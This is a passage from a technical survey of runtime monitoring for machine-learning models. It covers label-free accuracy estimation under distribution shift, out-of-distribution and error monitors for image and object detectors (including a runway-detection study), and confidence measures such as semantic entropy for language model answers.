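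Agreement methods train a second copy of the model from a different random starting point and use the share of new cases on which the two copies agree as the estimated accuracy. With two classes, the copies disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate of e and both are wrong on a share b of the cases, they disagree on a share 2(e − b). The estimate is correct only if this equals e, which requires b = e/2, so that exactly half of each copy's errors are shared with the other. Suppose a shift raises both error rates to 30%, with both copies wrong on the same 25% of cases. They disagree on only 10% of cases, so the estimated accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy is 70%.

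### Models that predict a number

A regression model predicts a number, such as a delivery time in minutes, usually without a probability that could be averaged. Direct loss estimation trains a second model on old labeled cases to predict the first model's absolute or squared error from the inputs and the first model's prediction. Averaging these predicted errors over new cases estimates the first model's mean error. The old cases must not come from the first model's training data, because its errors there are usually smaller than in use.

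Suppose a model's delivery-time predictions are off by an average of four minutes in town and ten in the countryside. With 80% of deliveries in town, the mean error is 5.2 minutes. If only half the deliveries are in town, the estimated mean error rises to seven minutes, which is correct if the error in each area has not changed. If roadworks that the model has no record of double the errors in town, the true mean is nine minutes, but the estimate is still seven.

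Direct loss estimation therefore assumes that the expected error for a given input and prediction stays the same, and that the old data include inputs similar to the new ones. Tree-based models are particularly bad at extrapolating. A random forest trained to predict errors of up to 30 minutes can't predict a larger one, even if the first model's errors exceed 30 minutes in a new region.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about the new data |
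|---|---|---|
| CBPE | A calibrated probability for each output | Each score is right as often as before |
| PAPE | Probabilities and labeled old inputs | P(Y\|X) is unchanged and the old data cover the new inputs |
| ATC | A score and old labels | The share of low scores still equals the error rate |
| DoC | A score and old labels | Overconfidence is unchanged, or a learned rate still applies |
| Agreement | A second trained copy | The copies disagree as often as one of them errs |
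| Direct loss estimation | Old cases with numerical errors | Similar inputs and predictions have similar errors |

### Tests on images

On image benchmarks, these estimators can work well under mild shifts and fail badly under severe ones. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, compared them on 13 classification tasks with 18 to 259 models per task. They estimated each model's accuracy on shifted images and checked the estimate against the true labels. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of their comparisons.

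| Change in the images | DoC | ATC | ATC with distance check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, artificially corrupted | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Tissue slides with different staining | 7.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 55.4 | 46.0 | 26.2 | 42.4 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 61.4 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 34.6 |

Confidence estimators tend to overestimate accuracy under natural shifts, because networks often remain confident about images unlike any in their training data. Roschewitz and Glocker's distance check counts a prediction as wrong if the image's embedding is farther from its 25 nearest training images than 99% of ordinary validation images are from theirs. Across the tasks, the check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30%, but it made the estimate worse on a set of animal photographs where the validation data lacked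 some of the species.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. Their method, FRAP, adds predictions from CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. It rescales CLIP's predictions, blends them with the monitored network's own and uses the blend in place of the labels. It then sets a threshold as ATC does. They tested FRAP on 18 combinations of dataset and shift.

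| Method | Average error, in points | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| DoC | 12.7 | 2.0 | 22.4 |
| Agreement | 14.9 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

FRAP had the lowest average error but was the best method on only 6 of the 18 combinations. On shifted digits, plain average confidence was off by 2.0 points and FRAP by 12.4. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside predictions with random ones, the average error was 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC, so CLIP's knowledge may explain less of the gain than the design suggests. Even an error of 6.5 points is large for an operator who wants to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

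On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, Roschewitz and Glocker measured an error of 1.2 points for ATC, while Li and colleagues measured 14.1. Li and colleagues included networks saved at different stages of training, which may account for some of the gap. An estimator's published error is therefore a poor guide to its error on another network, even with the same kind of images.

Better calibration didn't always give better estimates either. For some datasets, Li and colleagues could lower CLIP's calibration error by replacing FRAP's learned temperature with a small fixed one, but the average estimation error rose slightly, to 6.6 points. FRAP's estimates depended on whether CLIP's confidence was on the same scale as that of the network it was blended with.

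### Tests on tabular data

Białek and colleagues ran the largest test on tables, using US census records. For each of the 50 states, they trained five kinds of model on 2015 data to answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is employed. They used labeled data from 2016 as the reference, then estimated performance on 2017 and 2018 data in batches of 2,000 people and compared the estimates with the true values. Removing unsuitable cases left 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches.

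PAPE had the lowest error for accuracy, AUROC and F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct. In the 2024 version of the paper, Białek and colleagues report that PAPE had the lowest error for nearly every size of performance change, while CBPE and importance weighting were about equally accurate. They also varied the batch size from 100 to 5,000 for one model in California. All the methods did worse with small batches, and importance weighting worsened the most.

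The test is limited because it evaluated each model on data from its own state that was only two or three years newer than the training data, so the relation between features and labels had little time to change. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which developed both CBPE and PAPE.

Kivimäki and colleagues compared average confidence, a simple estimator of accuracy, with more complex estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence beat the others in many cases, but the ranking varied greatly from case to case.

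Methods that assume covariate shift do much worse when the labels shift as well. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, created 292 shifts in three tabular datasets by splitting each dataset on a single feature. They measured a model's error as the average gap between its predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Importance weights from a classifier, like those in PAPE's first two steps, gave good estimates of this error. The estimates were off by 0.026 on average where the error had risen most, by 0.11 to 0.21. In a second test, the researchers also raised the share of positive labels from 20% in the old data to 50% in the new. The largest rises in error were then 0.27 to 0.34, and the estimates were off by 0.249, almost as much as the error had risen.

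Their own method, EPA, was off by only 0.009 and 0.064 in those two groups. It also reweights old labeled cases. It sorts each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and finds weights that make the old share of cases in each bin match the new share, without estimating how common each exact combination of features has become. Among the weights that do so, it picks the set closest to equal weighting, which prevents a few cases from dominating.

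EPA also did better than the classifier weights on census data from different states and years. Where the model's error had risen by 0.24 to 0.34, EPA's estimate was off by 0.055, compared with 0.167 for the classifier weights. EPA detected 98% of the harmful shifts and the classifier weights detected 84%, but every shift in that comparison was harmful, so the test could not measure false alarms. EPA's weights depend only on inputs and predictions, and Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work unless a single model could do well on both the old and the new data.

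A confidence estimate can be useful alongside a drift detector. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to the numerical columns of a consumer spending survey. A drift detector raised an alarm on every batch, but CBPE's estimate stayed within its limits, and the AUROC of one of their models fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. When they added stronger noise to a crime dataset, the AUROC fell from 90.2% to 81.1%, and both monitors raised alarms.

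Their experiments also show that an overall accuracy figure can miss a large rise in one kind of error. The researchers altered the age and race columns in records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The model's accuracy for the protected group fell from 63.9% to 59.8%, but the share of that group's non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70%. CBPE could estimate this share for each group separately only if the scores were calibrated within each group.

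Zafar and colleagues describe the added noise as covariate drift, but it can break the covariate shift assumption. If someone who earns 20,000 is recorded as earning 60,000, their chance of default is still that of a person who earns 20,000. The relation between the recorded feature and the label has changed, even though nothing has changed in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most work on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and it studies cases where the population changes and the data is also faulty. The lender should check for faulty columns before trusting any estimate based on scores.

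CBPE doesn't identify the cause of a fall in performance either. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) describes a method that divides an estimated fall among the features using Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could have shifted. This gives an engineer somewhere to start looking for the cause, but the method must first estimate the missing labels, which requires its own assumption.

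### How common concept shift is in tables

Whether the lender can rely on these estimates depends largely on how often P(Y|X) changes. The best available evidence for tabular data comes from WhyShift, the benchmark Liu and colleagues used. They took pairs of naturally different datasets, trained models on one and examined why the models did worse on the other. The original study covered 86,000 model configurations, and in 80% of 169 dataset pairs, performance fell mainly because P(Y|X) changed. A model's performance on the old data was a good guide to its performance on the new data only where changes in the inputs dominated.

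The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the researchers' earlier benchmark to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that changes in P(Y|X) are the most common. In its tests, training methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

People tend to label images consistently, and a cyclist is still a cyclist in another town, so most shifts in image data affect only the inputs, as *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains. Tables more often lack a relevant variable, such as the competitor's prices in the shopping example. For estimators used on images, the main danger is therefore a confident score for an unfamiliar input, which a distance check can often detect. Distance checks cannot detect the main danger on tables, which is a familiar input with a new outcome.

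WhyShift doesn't show how likely the lender is to face a concept shift next month. Its researchers chose the datasets, and its pairs include different places, whereas the lender compares its own borrowers over time. PAPE's good results within single states are consistent with the relation between inputs and outcomes changing more slowly in that setting. A recession or a new loan policy could still change that relation quickly, leaving the lender with an estimate that is too high and a confidence interval that makes it look precise.

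Once the labels arrive, the estimate can help explain why accuracy fell. In the earlier example, accuracy was 78% on the old data, the estimate for the new mix of borrowers was 69% and the measured accuracy was 63%. If the scores were calibrated for each kind of borrower, nine points of the drop came from the changed mix and six from a changed relation between features and outcomes. The changed mix suggests that the lender is attracting borrowers for whom the predictor is less accurate. The changed relation is a reason to retrain the predictor on recent loans.

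## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs in perception models

A delivery van with a camera needs a monitor that accepts or rejects images one at a time, because an estimate of last month's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the current image can be trusted. Such a monitor can check for operating conditions outside the detector's specification, for images unlike the training data, or for wrong outputs. These problems often occur together, but an image can have any one of them without the other two.

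### Operating conditions, training data and model scope

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written set of conditions, such as town streets in daylight. An image is outside the ODD if the van took it under other conditions. A monitor can often check this without the image, for example from the time of day and the van's position.

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The boundary has no written definition, and its exact position is a matter of judgment.

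The third boundary depends on the model's answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. Every other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The definition applies to one particular model, so a street scene can be in scope for one release of the van's detector and out of scope for the next.

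| Scene | Outside the ODD? | OOD? | OMS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A street in glaring low sun, with every box correct | No | Arguably | No |
| An ordinary street, with a pedestrian labeled as a cyclist | No | No | Yes |
| A horse on a town street, labeled as a cyclist | No | Yes | Yes |
| A street after dusk, like some in the training data, with every box correct | Yes | No | No |

It is hard to say whether the first scene is OOD because brightness changes by degrees. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't clear which step makes a photograph OOD. A monitor that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every error. It is much clearer whether the network is right about a given photograph. The network still recognized one cat at the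 brightest setting, and it misclassified one frog in an unaltered photograph.

A classifier with only cat and dog classes must mislabel a frog, so for classifiers, every object of an unknown class is also OMS. An object detector, however, can draw no box. If the labeling rules cover only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, drawing no box around a horse counts as correct, although the van must not hit it. The company can fix this only by changing the requirements for the detector.

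Even new classes can be hard to separate from known ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that some images count as OOD because of their labels even though their content closely resembles a known class, as with animal subspecies. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "OOD" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC for detecting OOD images from 0.326 to 0.911.

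Authors also draw the boundaries differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A European sign that appears in very few training images is inside the ODD but out-of-distribution (OOD). The paper also counts as OOD a sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings, which Guérin and colleagues would call an in-distribution error.

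### Four scores for a single image

An image classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest of these probabilities, the simple confidence measure from the first section.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

A higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar image. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and another has 2, −6 and −7. The differences between the logits are the same, so MSP is 0.9995 for both images. The energy is about −10 for the first image and −2 for the second, so only the energy score shows that the second image produced much weaker evidence for every class.

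The energy score works only if unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits. *CURE-OOD* (2026) found the opposite in a model that predicts how long patients will survive. Familiar cases had strongly negative logits and unfamiliar ones had less negative logits, so the energy score misclassified familiar cases as unfamiliar, and vice versa, under most of the shifts in the benchmark.

A Mahalanobis monitor reads activations from an inner layer, usually the last one before the logits. It stores the average activations μ_c for each class c, along with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. For a new image with activations h, it computes the distance to the nearest class:

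d = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix makes the distance account for how much each activation normally varies. If two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance for the first and 0.25 for the second.

A box-abstraction monitor is a simpler method that stores the lowest and highest value of every activation in the training data for each class. These limits form a box with one dimension per activation. The monitor rejects a new image if any activation falls outside the box for the predicted class. Grouping the training images into clusters and giving each cluster its own box leaves less empty space inside the boxes.

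A single unusual training image can greatly enlarge a monitor's box. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and they argue that a monitor shouldn't treat those as normal. Leaving out such images raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, averaged over their tests. Precision, the share of rejected images that the model had misclassified, stayed at about 68%, though a statistical test found a slight decline.

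| Monitor | What it reads in use | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Class probabilities | A threshold |
| Energy score | All the logits | A threshold |
| Mahalanobis | Activations of an inner layer | Training activations sorted by class, and a threshold |
| Box abstraction | Activations of an inner layer and the predicted class | The range of each activation in the training data |

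The delivery company can use any of the four because it has the model itself. A company that rents an image classifier may get only probabilities, which rules out the last three. It can't calculate the energy from the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

Most of the literature calls these methods OOD detectors. The aircraft landing study from the first section, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, calls them OMS monitors because they read signals that the model produces. In that study's scheme, an OOD monitor may read only the input. Guérin and colleagues instead use the two terms for what a monitor has to detect in a test, so the same monitor can be tested for both.

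### The errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested whether methods that detect OOD images well also detect errors well. They used three standard collections of small images as ordinary data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. They tested each of the 27 OOD datasets with two network designs, for a total of 54 test cases.

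They first used the known answers to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which accepted every ordinary image and rejected every OOD one. On datasets with new classes, its median recall of model errors was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ordinary images. Its recall was even lower for altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

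The 0.93 figure probably overstates how useful OOD detection is, because new classes are far more common in such tests than in most real use. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 93.7% of 10,000 ordinary images and is also given 10,000 images of new classes. It makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If there are only 100 images of new classes, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

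They then compared six real monitors: MSP, the energy score, versions of both that clip the largest activations, Mahalanobis and box abstraction. The monitors ranked differently on the two tests. For example, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching OOD images. For the five monitors with a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on each test, which an operator without labeled errors couldn't do.

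*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) made much the same argument. It compared methods from four research fields, all presented as ways to catch a classifier's failures but seldom tested against each other. The tests included new classes, corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, such as a new kind of ape. MSP, the oldest and simplest method, did best overall.

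Jaeger and colleagues use a measure of success that also takes account of the classifier's accuracy. Some confidence methods change how the classifier trains, and a method that makes the classifier worse can add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC. To avoid rewarding this, they rank images from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average the results. If the answers to four images, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is about 0.15. A lower average is better, and extra errors raise it even if they are easy to detect.

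*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) lists four studies, including these two, which concluded that recent advances in OOD detection had not improved error detection. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found OOD methods poorly suited to detecting errors.

### Why detect unfamiliar inputs at all?

Hodge and colleagues defend OOD detection as part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. That argument rests on tests under specified conditions, so a vehicle's safety guarantees may no longer hold once it leaves those conditions, even if its next few outputs happen to be right. By this reasoning, it can be reasonable to reject a correct output because nobody had good grounds for relying on it.

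OMS detection has the right target, but nobody can tell during operation whether an image is in scope without knowing the correct answer. A monitor developed on known errors may miss an error with an entirely new cause. A check on the input, such as whether the image is far darker than any in the training data, doesn't require anyone to predict how the model will fail.

For new classes, detecting unfamiliar inputs partly coincides with detecting wrong outputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the mainstream task as rejecting images of unknown classes while continuing to classify the known ones. If the detector is perfect, every rejection prevents an error. The objection by Guérin and colleagues still applies to errors on known classes, so an operator who adds an OOD detector also needs a way to catch those.

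### Can a classifier recognize what it was never trained on?

A different criticism is that common OOD detectors are bad even at detecting OOD images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes from each other, not what separates them from everything else.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, since nothing in its training had required it to distinguish the two. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

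Confidence also doesn't reliably show whether an image is unfamiliar. A network may give low confidence to a familiar image that shows two known objects, and high confidence to an unfamiliar one that resembles a single class. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, MSP, the energy score and similar methods also accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

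To see how much better a detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from both ordinary and OOD images. A real monitor wouldn't have both to train on. Even this "oracle" made errors on the hardest dataset. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but it is a limit only for methods that separate the two groups with a linear boundary. Much of the gap between the oracle and Mahalanobis distance came from irrelevant activations. Keeping only the most useful directions improved Mahalanobis by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of OOD image were poor for others.

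Several obvious remedies have limits:

- Adding an "anything else" class works only for objects like those in its training examples. In their test, a network that had cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training the network to be unsure about a large set of outside images improved most results on new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by over ten points.
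- Larger networks with more varied training data do better, but the largest one they tried still left more than 5% irreducible error on a hard dataset.

Modeling the training images doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among ordinary inputs, so a perfect model of those inputs gives them the same score. But 2 is about 7.4 times as likely among OOD inputs as among ordinary ones, while −2 is about 400 times as likely among ordinary inputs. Detecting this difference requires some knowledge of the OOD inputs.

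*Decodable but Not Detectable* describes its finding as complementary to this argument. Some poor results come from a faulty benchmark, which its makers can correct, while others occur because the network never learned the relevant information.

The criticism matters less if the purpose is to catch errors. An alarm about a familiar but ambiguous image counts as false in an OOD test, yet the network may well be wrong about it. A network that recognizes pedestrians equally well in fog should give much the same output with or without fog, so no alarm is needed. But if the network confidently classifies a dog as a cat, the monitor misses both an unfamiliar input and an error.

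### From classifiers to object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, so a monitor always has an output to score. Scoring each box from an object detector can leave some failures undetected, such as a missed object, which has no box to score.

An object detector can miss an object, so there may be no box to score. It can also get the class right and the position wrong. The shifted box in the earlier example has an intersection over union of 0.67, which is correct under the usual cut-off of 0.5 but wrong under the cut-off of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues use for runways. The class confidence may be 0.95 whether the box counts as correct or wrong.

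Video adds a further difficulty because successive frames show nearly the same scene. If the van's detector misses 10% of pedestrians in any given frame and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the same pedestrian in nine consecutive frames is one in a billion. But if the misses occur because one pedestrian in ten wears clothes that the detector never recognizes, the miss rate per frame is still 10%, and the detector misses those pedestrians in every frame.

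One response is to judge the whole image instead of each box. A monitor can check contrast or brightness, or use a second model trained to recognize when the detector has missed something. Dario and colleagues cite one such model for traffic signs. An image-level monitor can raise an alarm even when the detector produces no boxes, but it may not show where the problem is. Its definition of an error also becomes very strict in scenes with many objects. If a detector has an independent 95% chance of handling each of ten objects correctly, it gets the whole image right only about 60% of the time.

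Temporal consistency checks, such as the flicker check from the first section, compare successive frames. They can also look for boxes that jump or change class, and for objects that appear suddenly. They can mistake a real event for an error, for example when a child runs out from between parked cars.

A redundant sensor can reveal an obstacle that the model misses in frame after frame, which consistency checks can't. If radar detects an obstacle eight metres ahead and the camera's detector has drawn no box there, the system can brake without identifying it. If the camera misses 2% of obstacles and the radar 5%, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle 0.1% of the time. Heavy rain that impairs both sensors would make joint misses more common. Dario and colleagues add that many complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network to check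 against.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects every image catches every error, so its costs have to count too. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures for this. In general, they compare how safe and how useful a whole system is with and without the monitor. When each image counts separately and every error is equally dangerous, they reduce to shares of all images:

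- Safety gain (SG) is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost (AC) is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

SG and RH add up to the model's error rate. Suppose a detector is wrong about 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 90 of the wrong outputs and 150 of the right ones. Then SG is 0.09, RH is 0.11 and AC is 0.15. The monitor rejects 45% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the right ones. Comparing these percentages shows whether the monitor does better than chance, since rejecting images at random would remove about the same share of each.

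In one example, Guerin and colleagues monitored a small image classifier using activations from one of its layers, on a test that included photographs with altered lighting. The monitor rejected 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones (safety gain 0.074, residual hazard 0.251, availability cost 0.154), so it did no better than rejecting answers at random.

Image-by-image results can also hide what happens to the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its detector finds a pedestrian in its path. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if the detector's boxes appeared implausibly. The researchers ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

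| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single false alarm ended the run, and if false alarms came independently in 6.5% of frames, the first would occur after about 15 frames on average. The simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time, because a real car could drive on after a needless stop. But the results show why *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends evaluating a monitor within its system, for example by running the same scenarios with and without it.

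Rejection isn't always safe either. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. Its SG was 0.805 when measured by the unsafe sites it rejected, but only 0.108 when measured by where the drone finally landed, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when there was no other.

### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor on one task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network fast enough to run on board. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. Each image contained one runway. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, misplaced it or drew a false box.

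The ODD monitor used position and attitude data, not the image, to check whether the aircraft was inside a landing cone. The cone is a set of limits on position and attitude, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. The written ODD also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather records to check. Only 64% of the original 12,212 training images were inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest.

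The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme relative to the training images.

The OMS monitor used box abstraction on the detector's last layer before the output. The researchers fitted it only to correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. The ODD and OOD monitors ran before the detector, and the OMS monitor ran after it.

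The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how often the detector is wrong about the images that get through.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
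| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 48% of the wrong outputs, but also 39% of the right ones. The model's outputs on the remaining images were only slightly more reliable than its outputs on the full set. The ODD monitor rejected about 453 images, and the model was wrong on 102 of them, compared with about 92 expected in a random selection of that size. Chance could explain that difference, and the OOD monitor's advantage over random rejection was even smaller. Only the OMS monitor clearly rejected wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones (20% versus 8%).

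Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But if the three monitors rejected the same shares of errors independently of each other, their combined gain would be about 0.102, slightly more than the actual 0.097. The result therefore doesn't show that each monitor catches its own kind of error. The ODD monitor may still be worth having because, as Hodge and colleagues explain, it is meant to enforce the conditions under which the detector has been tested.

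The second experiment used five types of corruption (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise) at three levels of severity. Applying each of the 15 combinations to all the test images gave 33,180 images. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor had nothing to detect. Five of the 15 cases show the range of results:

| Corruption | Detector's error rate | OOD: SG | OOD: AC | OMS: SG | OMS: AC |
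|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

In six of the 15 cases, the OOD monitor left a residual hazard of 0.000, but only by rejecting practically every image. With mild noise, the detector was still right about 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. With medium frosted blur, the monitor rejected 16% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the right ones, so its four properties did not help find the errors.

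The OMS monitor did badly with noise. At the severe level, it rejected 46% of the right outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues suggest that corruption that disturbs the detector also disturbs a monitor that reads its activations. Another likely cause is that the monitor examines the activations behind each predicted box, so it has nothing to reject if noise makes the detector miss the runway and draw no box.

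Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. They also treat each image separately, although an aircraft on approach takes many images of the same runway. Needlessly rejecting 31% of all images might matter little if the rejections were scattered and the next image was usually accepted, but if they all came in the last few seconds before touchdown, the aircraft would have no usable images of the runway when it most needed them.

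## Measuring confidence in a language model's answers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and each class has its own probability. A language model has no such list. It computes probabilities for tokens, one after another, and the probability of a whole answer is their product:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Here p_i is the probability of token i, given the question and the tokens before it. This number is a poor substitute for a class probability for three reasons.

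Many wordings can share one meaning. If the online shop's model gives a total probability of 90% to answers that mean "30 days", spread evenly over 20 phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only 4.5%. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of about 60% and one of 100 tokens about 0.6%, though the longer answer may be just as reliable. Several different answers may also be right. If a customer asks for an example of a gift under 20 euros and 50 products qualify, a faultless model may give each of them 2%.

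### Token probability

The usual way to handle length is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Length normalization averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, so if every token has a probability of 0.95, the score is ln 0.95 at any length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this normalization has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

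Averaging the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer can hide the model's low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose the model writes that a refund will arrive within 14 days, with a probability of 0.3 for "14" and 0.99 for each of the other nine tokens. The average, converted back to a probability, is 0.88. If the answer has 40 tokens and the other 39 each have a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 0.96.

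Token probabilities need no extra model calls, but the vendor must return them. They suit short answers that can be worded in only a few ways, such as a product code or a choice between "yes" and "no".

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. It has three steps:

1. Send the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling switched on.
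2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one, read as a reply to the question, implies the other. A second language model usually makes this judgment.
3. Estimate the probability p_c of each meaning c and calculate H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

The standard version estimates p_c from token probabilities. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the generated text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it did about as well.

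Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp. Of ten sampled answers, five mean 30 days, three mean 14 days and two mean 60 days. The discrete entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

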